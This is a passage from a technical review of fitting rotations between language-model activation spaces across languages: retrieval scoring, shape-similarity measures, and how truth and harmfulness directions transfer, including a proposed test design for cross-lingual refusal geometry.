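Zero error doesn't prove that the pairing was right, though. If we swap the first two counterparts by mistake, so that (1, 0) goes with (−1, 0) and (0, 1) with (0, 1), a reflection fits all three pairs exactly. We can catch the mistake with a fourth pair, because the reflection sends (2, 0) to (−2, 0) instead of its true counterpart, (0, 2). Researchers therefore test a rotation on pairs that they didn't use to fit it.

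### Retrieval and hubs

The usual score is precision at 1, the share of held-out items whose nearest neighbour after rotation is the correct translation. The score depends on how many incorrect candidates there are. When Zhou and colleagues fitted rotations between separately trained models, adding the training sentences to the candidates lowered precision at 1 from 88.7% to 77.5%.

Retrieval also suffers from hubs, which are points that lie close to a great many others. A hub can be the nearest neighbour of hundreds of words and the translation of only one. Conneau, Lample and colleagues introduced a correction called cross-domain similarity local scaling, or CSLS:

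CSLS(*x*, *y*) = 2 cos(*Wx*, *y*) − *r*(*Wx*) − *r*(*y*)

Here *r*(*Wx*) is the average cosine between the converted word and its nearest neighbours in the target language, and *r*(*y*) is the average cosine between the candidate translation and its nearest neighbours among the converted words. A hub has a high *r*(*y*), which lowers its score.

Suppose the converted embedding of "cat" has a cosine of 0.80 with a hub and 0.75 with "gato", the right answer. The hub ranks first by plain cosine. The hub's average cosine with its neighbours is 0.78, and that of "gato" is 0.50. If we leave out *r*(*Wx*), which is the same for both, the CSLS scores are 1.60 − 0.78 = 0.82 for the hub and 1.50 − 0.50 = 1.00 for "gato", so "gato" ranks first under CSLS.

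### From words to sentences

A sentence has one activation per token, so a researcher first has to reduce it to a single vector. Zhou and colleagues averaged the activations over a sentence's tokens and gave later tokens more weight, because in a left-to-right model their activations reflect more of the sentence. The alternative is to use the activation at a single token, usually the last. For a harmfulness test, it makes sense to fit the rotation at the same layer and token position as the harmfulness direction, and to wrap the neutral sentences in the same chat template as the requests.

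A rotation can still work when it is fitted at one position and applied at another. Zhou and colleagues applied their rotations, which they had fitted on sentence averages, to the English activation of a single country name. They then inserted the rotated activation into a model of another language, replacing the activation for a different country. This made the first country's capital a more likely answer in 66% to 85% of cases, depending on the language, compared with about half for random activations and 76% to 98% for activations from the receiving model itself.

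Centring matters because a rotation turns points about the origin and cannot shift them. Without centring, the language offset would add a large term to *M* unrelated to what the sentences mean. The averages should come from the fitting sentences only, as *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) does for words.

Researchers often have fewer sentence pairs than the model has dimensions. Ahmad and colleagues fitted rotations on 750 pairs in models with at least 3,072 dimensions. In a model with 4,096, the centred activations of 750 sentences span at most 749 directions, and the rotation can turn the other 3,347 in any way without changing the fit. In the two models where they checked, this made almost no difference, because at least 98% of the squared length of a new claim's activation lay within the fitted directions. But the new claims closely resembled those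 used for fitting. Two thirds of the whole set were about twin cities, shared borders or official languages. The activations of requests for bomb-making instructions may lie much further outside the directions that neutral sentences span.

When many rotations fit the training sentences equally well, the best remedy is to use more sentences. Another is to reduce the number of dimensions first. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* does this in one variant by keeping 256 principal components, the directions along which the training words vary most. Reducing dimensions this way could discard harmfulness altogether, since neutral sentences presumably vary little along it. A third option is to choose the best-fitting rotation that changes the activations least. This seems reasonable within a single multilingual model, because its languages already share axes.

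### Why a rotation and not any linear map

An unconstrained linear map between two spaces of 4,096 dimensions has nearly 17 million adjustable numbers. When there are fewer sentence pairs than dimensions, it can generally fit every training pair exactly, even if each English sentence is paired with a random Swahili one.

A rotation preserves angles, so it can't fit some pairs of points that a general linear map can. For example, a linear map can send (1, 0) to (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 1), but this turns a right angle into one of 45 degrees. Murphy and Brostow show that a rotation fits exactly only when the dot products between items already agree in the two spaces, up to a common scale. For 750 sentences, that means matching 280,875 pairwise distances. In practice, the match is approximate, and how far two languages depart from an exact match is a separate question.

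A rotation can partly fit even randomly paired words. In Murphy and Brostow's comparison of different models, the similarity after rotation was 0.77 for correctly paired words and 0.40 for shuffled ones. Comparisons that use a rotation therefore need one fitted on shuffled pairs as a baseline.

Whether a rotation works better than an unconstrained map on new data depends on the task and the amount of data. Zhou and colleagues fitted both on about 4,000 sentence pairs. The unconstrained map put new sentences closer to their targets on average (a mean squared error of 0.44, against 0.69 for the rotation) but retrieved the right translation less often (81.4%, against 88.7%). They suggest that it reduced the error by stretching some directions more than others, which distorted the angles that retrieval relies on. When Ahmad and colleagues fitted an unconstrained map on 750 pairs, truth judgements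 outside English were worse than with no correction.

Murphy and Brostow, who had 6,000 words to fit on, found the opposite. They took directions that make one model more likely to produce a given word, carried them into another model, and compared their side effects on other words with those of the second model's own directions. Halfway through the network, the correlation was 0.78 with a rotation and 0.85 with an unconstrained map. An unconstrained map can therefore be more accurate, but a rotation has an advantage in a test of shared geometry because it has less freedom to create a match itself.

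### The held-out concept test

To apply this to harmfulness, a researcher fits the rotation on neutral parallel sentences, then asks whether it also carries the Swahili harmfulness direction onto the English one. The steps are:

1. Collect several thousand parallel sentences that have nothing to do with harmful requests, and fit the rotation from Swahili to English.
2. Check on held-out neutral sentences that the rotation finds the right translations. If it doesn't, the test can't say anything about harmfulness.
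3. Compute the harmfulness direction separately in each language, from requests that played no part in the fit.
4. Rotate the Swahili direction and take its cosine with the English one.
5. Repeat the comparison with random directions, and with a rotation fitted on shuffled sentence pairs.

The cosine before rotation is needed too, because the two together distinguish four cases:

| Before rotation | After rotation | Likely meaning |
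|---|---|---|
| High | High | The directions are parallel and the rotation barely moves them |
| Low | High | Harmfulness is turned along with everything else in the language |
| High | Low | Harmfulness keeps its direction while other content turns |
| Low | Low | Harmfulness is represented differently, provided the noise ceiling is high |

The rotation must be fitted on text that contains no harmful requests, because for any two directions, some rotation takes one to the other. It only has to turn the plane that contains them and can leave all other dimensions unchanged. A rotation fitted on the concept directions themselves would align Swahili harmfulness perfectly with English harmfulness. This would not be evidence that the two languages represent harmfulness the same way, because the same method could align Swahili harmfulness with English sentences about football.

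Including harmful and harmless requests in the fitting sentences causes a milder form of the same problem. Each request and its translation add a product of the two languages' harmfulness directions to *M*. These products all have the same sign, so they add up, while accidental differences in topic and wording partly cancel. The fitted rotation will therefore line up the two directions even if they were unrelated beforehand.

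Deciding which sentences are neutral takes judgement. Ordinary news contains plenty of crime and war, so a rotation fitted on it may match dangerous topics across the two languages. Removing all such sentences makes the test stricter, but it may leave the harmfulness direction mostly outside the fitted directions, where the rotation is arbitrary. If 36% of the squared length of each language's harmfulness direction lies within the space spanned by the fitted directions, even a perfect match within that space gives a cosine of only about 0.36. Researchers should report this share along with the result. A reasonable compromise is to keep news about dangerous topics in the fit and compute the harmfulness direction from matched pairs of requests that differ in intent but not in topic.

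The choice of random directions also affects the result. *SteerCheck* (2026), which audits experiments that add directions to activations, describes three kinds. One kind is drawn evenly from the whole space. After rotation, such a direction will have a cosine near zero with the English harmfulness direction, so it is a very weak baseline. Another kind is drawn from the eight directions along which activations vary most, which makes chance agreement more likely.

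The third kind uses the real contrast pairs but reverses the subtraction in a random selection of them. Reversing the same pairs in both languages shuffles the labels jointly, so both directions represent the same arbitrary mixture of content. If harmfulness and these mixtures both reach a cosine of 0.8 after rotation, the rotation aligns harmfulness, but no better than it aligns arbitrary content. If the mixtures reach 0.8 and harmfulness only 0.3, the difference between the two languages is specific to harmfulness.

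Reversing pairs at random can fail to remove all of the concept, a problem that *SteerCheck* also measures. If 60 of 100 pairs keep their original order, a fifth of the harmfulness difference remains. Reversing exactly half of the pairs avoids most of this problem.

### How close existing studies come

No published study appears to have run this test on harmfulness between two languages. In related work, *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) computes a map that moves harmful queries in low-resource languages towards the activations that lead to refusal in high-resource ones. But it fits the map on harmful and harmless examples to repair the model, so the result can't show that the languages already had matching geometry.

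Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, come closest in method, although they compare models rather than languages. They rotated activations between Llama 3.1 8B, a transformer, and Falcon-Mamba, which processes text without attention. A harm probe carried over by the rotation reached an AUROC of 1.00 on matched pairs of requests. When they held out the hardest category of XSTest, the carried-over probe scored 0.75 and the second model's own probe scored 0.78.

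However, they fitted their maps on harmful and harmless prompts, so the rotation could have learned that contrast. When they fitted it on mismatched prompts as a control, the AUROC fell to 0.33, which rules out a rotation that works regardless of the pairing. The control doesn't show that the match extends beyond harmfulness, because mismatching also pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones. Shuffling the prompts within each class would be more informative. If the probe still transferred, that would show that fitting the rotation requires only the class labels.

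Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, mapped activations between three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, fitting the mapping on neutral text rather than text about the concepts being tested. They then used it to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the receiving model's above-chance AUROC. Directions for changing the model's behaviour generally kept less of their effect, but most of those comparisons were inconclusive under the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

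Sadeghi and Becker used a rotation only as a control. Their main maps were unconstrained, so probes and concept directions have to be carried over differently. If a map doubles the second coordinate, a difference of (1, 1) between two texts becomes (1, 2), but a probe with weights (1, 1) has to become (1, ½) to give every text the same score as before. A rotation changes directions and probes in the same way, so one calculation covers both.

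Some evidence also suggests that a good fit on ordinary words does not guarantee agreement on values. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages. They fitted rotations between models on 3,000 common English words, then compared where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as individual versus collective. The bilingual models differed more from the English-only models than English-only models with different random starting points differed from each other, and the gap was largest in the middle layers.

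Those models have only 310 million parameters, and all the words were English, so the finding may not apply to harmful requests in two languages within one large model. But Mukherjee and colleagues' baseline would improve the harmfulness test. Comparing two independent sets of English paraphrases in the same model would show how much disagreement to expect when the language doesn't change.

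## Checking whether two spaces have the same shape

A rotation can map one language's activations exactly onto another's only if the two sets of points have the same shape, meaning that any two sentences are as far apart as their translations. Researchers call such spaces isomorphic, but they usually mean that the shapes are roughly the same, since no two real languages match exactly. They first argued about how rough the match is when aligning word embeddings, and much of that argument also applies to language models. A shape score is easy to get because it needs no labels for the concept, and some versions don't even need translations. But a good score for the whole space is weak evidence that the two languages represent any one concept the same way.

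### When alignment without a dictionary fails

Methods that align word embeddings without a dictionary have only the shapes of the two spaces to work from. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) examined the method of Conneau, Lample and colleagues, and turned each language's embeddings into a graph by joining every word to its nearest neighbours. If two spaces have the same shape, the graph for a set of words should match the graph for their translations, but it usually didn't. Of ten random samples of frequent English nouns, only one had the same graph as its Spanish translations.

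Since an exact match is too much to ask, they also measured how different two graphs are. For each graph they computed the Laplacian, *L* = *D* − *A*. The table *A* has a 1 wherever two words are joined, and *D* lists on its diagonal how many words each word is joined to. They kept the *k* largest eigenvalues of each Laplacian, with *k* just large enough to cover 90% of the total in at least one graph, and added up the squared differences:

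Δ = Σ (λ₁ᵢ − λ₂ᵢ)²

Suppose the English graph joins "cat" to "dog" and "dog" to "wolf", while the Spanish graph joins all three words to one another. The eigenvalues are 3, 1 and 0 for English and 3, 3 and 0 for Spanish. In each case the two largest make up at least 90% of the total, so Δ = (3 − 3)² + (1 − 3)² = 4. Identical graphs have a Δ of 0, but so do some different graphs, because they can have the same eigenvalues.

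The table compares Δ with translation accuracy. The last column is for a rotation fitted on words that both languages spell identically.

| Languages | Δ | Accuracy, no dictionary | Accuracy, identical words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 2.07 | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| English–Polish | 2.56 | 46.8% | 52.6% |
| English–Turkish | 3.14 | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| English–Hungarian | 3.27 | 45.1% | 46.6% |
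| Estonian–Finnish | 3.98 | 29.6% | 24.4% |
| English–Greek | 5.01 | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| English–Estonian | 6.61 | 0.0% | 31.5% |
| English–Finnish | 7.33 | 0.1% | 28.0% |

Alignment without a dictionary also collapsed for English and Spanish when the texts came from different domains, such as parliamentary debates for one language and medical documents for the other. The same happened when the two languages' embeddings were trained with different algorithms. Accuracy was 81.9% when both sets came from skip-gram, which learns to predict a word's neighbours, but 0.0% when the Spanish set came from CBOW, which learns to predict a word from its neighbours. Yet the CBOW embeddings captured similarity between Spanish words about as well as the skip-gram ones.

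These collapses don't prove that the spaces have different shapes, because they are partly failures of the search. The last column of the table shows that a rotation from English to Finnish can find 28% of translations, but the dictionary-free method didn't find that rotation. With different random starting points, the same method did roughly as well for Greek, Estonian and Finnish as for Turkish in about one run in ten.

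The search can also fail when the shapes match perfectly. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so shape alone can't show which corner of one square corresponds to which corner of another. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes the general point that two spaces can be aligned without known pairs only if each contains enough information to identify the correspondence. Parallel sentences remove this difficulty by supplying known pairs.

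### Distant languages or too little text

Patra and colleagues compared the shapes of two spaces using the Gromov–Hausdorff distance. Each word in either language has a distance to the nearest word in the other language. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance is the smallest value that the largest of these distances can take when the spaces are rotated or reflected. Computing it exactly is intractable, so they computed a lower bound from the 5,000 most frequent words in each language.

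The distance was 0.17 between English and French, 0.50 between English and Hindi, and 0.92 between English and Korean. Russian and Ukrainian, which are closely related, were 0.18 apart. Across only nine language pairs, the distance correlated more strongly with dictionary-free accuracy than Δ did (0.87 versus 0.61 in absolute value).

Patra and colleagues conclude that rotations work less well for distantly related languages. But Swedish, a much closer relative of English than Russian is, was slightly farther from English (0.46) than Russian was (0.44). The embeddings came from Wikipedia, and a bot wrote most of the articles in the Swedish edition. Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard point this out in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (2020), where they ask whether the training text explains more of the differences between embeddings than the languages do.

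They began by aligning English with English and found that alignment doesn't always work even within one language. When they trained one set of embeddings on a small part of Wikipedia and the other on all of it, they needed about a million sentences to align frequent words perfectly and five million for rare ones. Most low-resource languages have smaller Wikipedias than that.

They then trained Spanish embeddings on as little text as other languages have. The score below is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a word 1 if its correct translation ranks first, ½ if second, and so on. In each sampled row, both languages in a pair have the same amount of text.

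| Training text | Spanish | Basque | Spanish | Quechua |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.572 | 0.066 |
| Random samples of equal size | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.037 | 0.054 |
| Samples on the same topics | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.081 | 0.060 |
| Same topics, word endings removed | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.052 | 0.041 |

When Spanish was limited to as little text as Quechua, it was just as hard to align with English. But both scores are near zero, too low to show a difference between the languages. The Basque comparison is more informative. Using equal amounts of text on the same topics narrowed the gap between Spanish and Basque from 0.291 to 0.243, so most of it remained. Removing word endings narrowed it to 0.129, but mainly by making Spanish worse, which is weak evidence that endings made Basque harder to align.

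Vulić and colleagues say that differences in performance come mostly from the amount of text and training. Their simulations show that too little text is enough to ruin a match, but the Basque figures suggest that it isn't always the main reason for a poor one. If a language model has a poor match between English and Amharic, the cause may be a shortage of text or something else, and a developer can fix only the shortage.

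### Changing the training or the map

Training word embeddings for two languages together gives them more similar shapes than training them separately. Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches on the same parallel texts in *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings*. For Finnish and English, joint training lowered Δ from 115.9 to 28.9 and raised accuracy from 26.3% to 65.2%. For German and English, it raised accuracy only from 65.3% to 70.6%. They computed Δ on 10,000 words, so their Δ values aren't comparable with the ones above.

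The joint method had an advantage, however, because it learned from words already matched across the two languages, while the mapping method had no dictionary. Multilingual language models fall between the two, since they train on all their languages together but see relatively few direct translations. The result is therefore encouraging for these models, but it doesn't settle how well their representations match across languages.

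Another response is to use a non-linear map. *LNMAP* (Mohiuddin, Bari and Joty, 2020) first compressed each language's embeddings with a small neural network, then used a dictionary of 1,000 words to train non-linear maps between the compressed spaces. Accuracy for low-resource languages was about 18 percentage points higher on average than with an established linear method. For high-resource pairs, a linear compression step worked better than a non-linear one.

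A non-linear map works well for translating words but poorly for testing whether two languages share a concept direction. If a map squares every number, the step from 1 to 2 becomes a step of 3, and the equal step from 2 to 3 becomes a step of 5. With many dimensions, a step can also turn by a different amount at each point, so a single harmfulness direction in English can become many directions in the other language.

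Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *IsoVec*, left the map linear and changed the embeddings. They trained each language to predict words and to match the shape of a fixed English space at the same time, minimising

(1 − β) × prediction error + β × shape mismatch

With a dictionary, the best version of the method raised accuracy from 14.4% to 17.1% for Ukrainian and from 15.2% to 16.9% for Bengali, but barely helped Tamil. The method helped most when the mismatch was worst, with English embeddings that came from a different algorithm and a different kind of text. In that case, ordinary dictionary-free alignment scored 0% in all three languages, and training for shape raised accuracy to 13.5% for Bengali, 13.1% for Ukrainian and 6.8% for Tamil.

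*GRI* (Ali, Hu and colleagues, 2023) also gave related words such as "terrible" and "horrible" similar representations, which raised the Ukrainian score to 28.0%. Its network of related words included English words from the test dictionary, so part of the gain may not carry over to new words.

Shape scores did not reliably predict translation accuracy in Marchisio and colleagues' experiments. One of their scores, relational similarity, is the correlation between the cosines of all word pairs in one language and the cosines of their translations in the other. Across 25 training runs per language, runs with higher relational similarity tended to be less accurate for Ukrainian and Tamil (a correlation of −0.54 in both), although better-matched spaces should translate more accurately. These scores can be used to distinguish Spanish from Finnish, but small differences between layers or training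 runs for a single language pair may not be meaningful.

### Separately trained language models

Zhou and colleagues brought the question up to date with Goldfish, a family of small transformers that each learn from text in a single language. They measured shape with centered kernel alignment, or CKA. After subtracting each language's average, one computes the dot product between every two sentences in one language and puts the results in a table. A second table holds the dot products between their translations. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, each treated as one long list. If *X* and *Y* contain the centred activations, with one sentence per row, this simplifies to

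CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1. It equals 1 when one set of points is a rotated and uniformly scaled copy of the other.

Across 36 pairs of languages, the average CKA in the last layer was 0.78 when sentences were matched with their translations and 0.17 when the pairings were shuffled. The models had only 125 million parameters each, and their shared architecture might explain some of the match. But five models of about a billion parameters, from different research groups and in different languages, gave similar averages of 0.71 and 0.18.

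Language distance and the amount of training text both seem to matter here. The match improved steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. Among models with the most text, the match was still better for languages with similar grammar. English and German scored 0.82, Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64, and the correlation between grammatical distance and CKA was −0.64. Models that predicted text less well also matched less well, but the correlation between prediction error and CKA was weaker (−0.43).

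Low-resource languages matched English surprisingly well in the middle layer, with scores of 0.82 for Swahili and 0.81 for Amharic. The shuffled baseline was 0.24 for Swahili but 0.41 for Amharic, so the Amharic match is less impressive than its raw score makes it look. Zhou and colleagues did not test rotations for these languages.

For the main languages, rotation raised the success rate at finding translations from near zero to more than half. CKA on the test sentences was 0.713 both before and after, because a rotation leaves dot products unchanged. Two spaces can therefore have a high CKA even when a probe trained in one is useless in the other. In a multilingual model, CKA can show whether some rotation might align English and Swahili, but not whether they use the same directions for anything.

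Rotation also mattered for transferring information about capital cities between models, since unrotated English activations tended to make the intended capital less likely. But even where the overall match is good, some kinds of information transfer much better than others. When Zhou and colleagues moved rotated activations from the English model to the German one, the right answer became more likely in 75% of cases for the country a city is in, but in only 53% for the continent a country is in. Activations from the German model itself did this in 96% and 88% of cases, respectively.

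### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks grow, their representations converge on a common model of the world, whether they learn from text, images or something else. If that is right, English and Swahili models should also converge, since both languages describe the same world. The steady improvement with more training text fits this prediction. But much of the evidence for the original hypothesis comes from similarity scores, and two papers from 2026 show that these scores can easily mislead.

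*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some similarity scores rise simply because a model is larger. One cause is the number of dimensions. If two sets of *n* points are unrelated and spread evenly in *d* dimensions, their expected CKA is about *d* / (*n* + *d*). With 1,000 sentences and 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.80, higher than the average of 0.78 for real translations in Goldfish. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, which lowers this baseline, but researchers still have to measure it.

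The other cause is depth, since deeper models give a researcher who reports only the best-matching layers more chances of a lucky match.

The correction is to shuffle the sentence pairs many times, repeating any search over layers each time, and to use a high percentile of the shuffled scores as a threshold. Scores at or below the threshold become 0, and higher scores are rescaled so that a perfect match is still 1. If the threshold were 0.17, a raw score of 0.78 would become (0.78 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17) = 0.73. After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity in larger models mostly disappeared for CKA and other whole-space scores. Agreement about which items are nearest neighbours remained, but not agreement about how far apart those neighbours are.

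This criticism only slightly weakens the Goldfish results, because Zhou and colleagues compared matched scores with shuffled ones and reported scores from a fixed layer. They used only one shuffle per language pair, which is too few to set a threshold, but the gap between matched and shuffled scores is so wide that more shuffles would be unlikely to close it.

The surviving agreement about neighbours is weaker than the agreement a rotation requires. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes relational structure (which items are close to which) from agreement on the distances themselves. When a rubber sheet stretches and bends, neighbouring points can stay neighbours, but a straight line drawn on it, which here stands for a concept direction, is less likely to stay straight.

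In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) questioned even the agreement about neighbours. Huh and colleagues had taken 1,024 images with captions, found each image's ten nearest images and each caption's ten nearest captions, and counted the overlap. When Koepke and colleagues repeated this with one image model and one language model, the overlap was 13.5%. It fell to 0.8% when the neighbours were drawn from 15 million items.

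In a small collection, the closest item to a picture of a car may be the only other vehicle, so it is the nearest match in both models. In a large one, the closest item in the image model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while the closest in the language model is a caption about the same make of car. The overlap between the two models' neighbours stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two image models, still had similar neighbours at small scales. Image and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them.

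Two languages should match better than images and text do, because a translation preserves far more detail than a caption. But the same problem could easily affect a harmfulness test. In a thousand sentences on varied subjects, the neighbours of a request about poisoning someone will probably be other requests about poison in both languages. A model could produce this match by representing only the topic, so this test needs hard negatives too.

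### One direction in a large space

A shape score combines everything that varies between sentences, and most of that has nothing to do with harm. Suppose harmfulness accounts for 0.5% of the variance in a set of activations. A linear map that lost harmfulness completely could still account for 99.5% of the variance. A rotation can't remove a component, but it can map it to the wrong direction. The error would then be 0.5% for the variance missing from the right direction plus 0.5% for the variance added in the wrong one, so the rotation would still account for 99%.

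CKA is even less sensitive, because it roughly squares each component's share of the variance. In the imaginary model below, the first number mostly represents topic and the second something much smaller.

| Request | English | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, about chemistry | (10, 1) | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Harmless, about chemistry | (10, −1) | (10, −1) | (−10, −1) |
| Harmful, about computers | (−10, 1) | (−10, −1) | (−10, 1) |
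| Harmless, about computers | (−10, −1) | (−10, 1) | (10, −1) |

English and language A have a CKA of 0.9999, but harmful and harmless requests in language A both average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and no linear probe can separate them. English and language B have a CKA of 0.0001 because the first number represents something different in each language. But the second number is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones in both languages, so an English harmfulness probe that uses only the second number works perfectly in language B.

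Real models will rarely be this extreme, but the Goldfish results show how uneven a match can be. At layer 8, the rotation from English to French retrieved the right sentence 98% of the time. But when English was paired with French, Russian, Chinese or Arabic, the error left after rotation at that layer was 79% to 93% as large as the target activations. Between 88% and 93% of the squared error lay outside the ten directions along which the target activations varied most.

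Zhou and colleagues suggest that such an error can be harmless if it lies in directions the model doesn't use. That is plausible for retrieval, which depends mainly on the directions with the most variance. It is risky to assume this for harmfulness, which may vary little across ordinary sentences but still determine whether a model refuses. They also warn that a few high-variance components can dominate CKA.

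A direct check is to score English sentences along the English harmfulness direction and their translations along the direction the rotation predicts, then correlate the two sets of scores. In the table, where no rotation is needed, the correlation is 0 for language A and 1 for language B, the opposite of what one would expect from CKA. As in the held-out concept test, the sentences should include matched harmful and harmless requests that were not used to fit the rotation.

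## Truth and honesty across languages

Ahmad and colleagues have made the fullest attempt to apply a rotation to a value-related concept, truth. They shifted and rotated the activations of eight models while the models were running, so that statements in seven languages aligned with their English versions, and the models became better at judging which statements were true. Honesty, which depends on what the speaker believes, has had no comparable test. One study reports that a probe trained on English lies detects lies perfectly in four other languages, but the probe could do this just by recognising the instruction to lie.

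### Finding truth in each language

A rotation can help only if the model already distinguishes true from false statements in the other language. In *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a separate probe in each of 16 languages on 1,496 statements such as "The city of Lyon is in France", translated with Google Translate. In Gemma 7B, accuracy was 99% in English, German, French, Spanish and Indonesian, but 54% to 81% in the nine languages they classed as low-resource. In Qwen 7B, accuracy in those nine languages was 39% to 67%.

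Some of these scores are too low to be due to chance. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy in Burmese was 33%, while guessing on about 300 test statements would rarely give less than 44%. Such low scores could occur if the dataset contains each city twice, once with the right country and once with a wrong one. A probe trained on the true statement about Lyon may learn only to associate Lyon with "true", and so misclassify the false statement in the test.

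Ahmad and colleagues studied languages with much more text on the web, and most of their models are newer and larger. Their probes averaged an AUROC of 0.910 outside English and 0.935 in English.

A high score doesn't prove that a probe has found truth, even in English. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The probe was 82% accurate on new questions from that set but only 54% on eight other sets. Training on about 40 varied sets raised accuracy to about 70% on kinds of task not used in training.

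Probes trained on simple statements can do better than that. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared published truth probes with classifiers that use only the words and letter sequences in a statement. The text-only classifiers were 97% to 99% accurate on statements comparing two numbers, so a probe's success there is little evidence that it detects truth. But when trained on the number statements and tested on statements about what Spanish words mean, the classifiers were only 49% accurate, while the published probes were 97% accurate. The probes achieved (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the possible improvement over the text-only score.

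### A shift and a rotation in a running model

Ahmad and colleagues call their correction RoSh, for rotation and shift. They tested it on instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using 1,500 claims, half of them true. Each claim exists in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. They prompted each model in the claim's language to answer TRUE or FALSE, and the score is how strongly its output favors TRUE.

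In their toy example, the first number in an activation separates true claims from false ones in English, and the second does so in Arabic. Suppose the model calls a claim true if the first number is above zero. The table shows the effect of each half of the correction.

| Activations | True claims | False claims | Scores, true | Scores, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (2, 1), (2, −1) | (−2, 1), (−2, −1) | 2 | −2 |
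| Arabic, unchanged | (4, 7), (6, 7) | (4, 3), (6, 3) | 4 or 6 | 4 or 6 |
| Arabic, shift only | (−1, 2), (1, 2) | (−1, −2), (1, −2) | −1 or 1 | −1 or 1 |
| Arabic, rotation only | (7, 6), (7, 4) | (3, 6), (3, 4) | 7 | 3 |
| Arabic, both | (2, 1), (2, −1) | (−2, 1), (−2, −1) | 2 | −2 |

The shift alone moves the Arabic average, (5, 5), onto the English one, (0, 0), but true and false claims still get the same scores. A quarter turn around the Arabic average alone puts the claims in the right order, but every score is above zero, so the model would classify all four claims as true. Both steps are needed to restore the English judgements. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the quarter turn from the four pairs of translations without using the true/false labels.

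Both steps are reversible, so they can't add information to an activation or remove any. If the model judges claims better afterwards, the information it needed must already have been in the activation. We couldn't conclude this with an unconstrained linear map, because it can also improve a score by deleting information that interfered with the model's judgments.

In the real models, Ahmad and colleagues applied the correction at the last token of the prompt, in up to three layers. They fitted it on 750 claims and tested it on the other 750. The table gives AUROCs, averaged over the seven other languages where relevant.

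| Model | English | Others, before | Others, after | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.857 | 0.740 | 0.829 | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.834 | 0.704 | 0.809 | 80% |
| Gemma 9B | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.865 | 69% |
| Mistral 24B | 0.888 | 0.866 | 0.878 | 53% |
| Gemma 27B | 0.860 | 0.833 | 0.844 | 42% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.885 | 0.879 | 0.889 | over 100% |
| DeepSeek 67B | 0.875 | 0.861 | 0.872 | 80% |
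| Llama 70B | 0.879 | 0.865 | 0.883 | over 100% |
| Average | 0.870 | 0.823 | 0.859 | 75% |

English led by 0.046 on average before the correction and by 0.011 after it. The two smallest models accounted for two thirds of the original lead. In the other six, the original lead averaged only 0.02, so there was little to correct.

The largest improvement was in Arabic on Llama 3B, where AUROC rose from 0.523, close to chance, to 0.841. Portuguese on Mistral 7B rose from 0.646 to 0.896. But Arabic also started low in two other models and stayed low, rising from 0.585 to 0.674 in Mistral 7B and from 0.642 to 0.658 in DeepSeek. AUROC improved in 51 of the 56 combinations of model and language, and the largest decline was 0.005.

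Ahmad and colleagues compared RoSh with several altered versions. The average AUROC outside English was 0.853 with RoSh and 0.820 with no correction. It was 0.786 with an unconstrained linear map, 0.658 with a random rotation and 0.621 with a rotation fitted on mismatched claims. The benefit therefore depends on matching each claim with its own translation.

### How the gain can exceed the read-out loss

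A model can judge claims less accurately in Arabic because its activations contain less information about truth, or because its later layers make less use of that information. Ahmad and colleagues distinguished these explanations by comparing each model's answers with the output of a probe on its activations. The figures are averages over the eight models, and rounding causes small discrepancies.

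| AUROC | English | Others, before | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.935 | 0.910 | not applicable |
| Model's own answer | 0.870 | 0.823 | 0.859 |
| Lost between probe and answer | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0.051 |

The probe scores 0.026 lower outside English than in English, and this part of the gap reflects information the models don't encode. The models' answers score below the probe by 0.086 outside English and by 0.066 in English, which adds 0.021 to the gap. Only this second part comes from the models failing to express in their answers what they encode. Yet RoSh raised AUROC outside English by 0.036, which is more than the second part.

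This is possible because the 0.021 counts only the loss beyond the loss in English. Answers outside English fall short of the probe by 0.086 in total, and RoSh can recover any part of that. After the correction, they lose 0.015 less than the English answers do. This offsets part of the 0.026 that the models don't encode, leaving a gap of 0.011. RoSh therefore closes 75% of the gap, even though read-out failure caused less than half of it.

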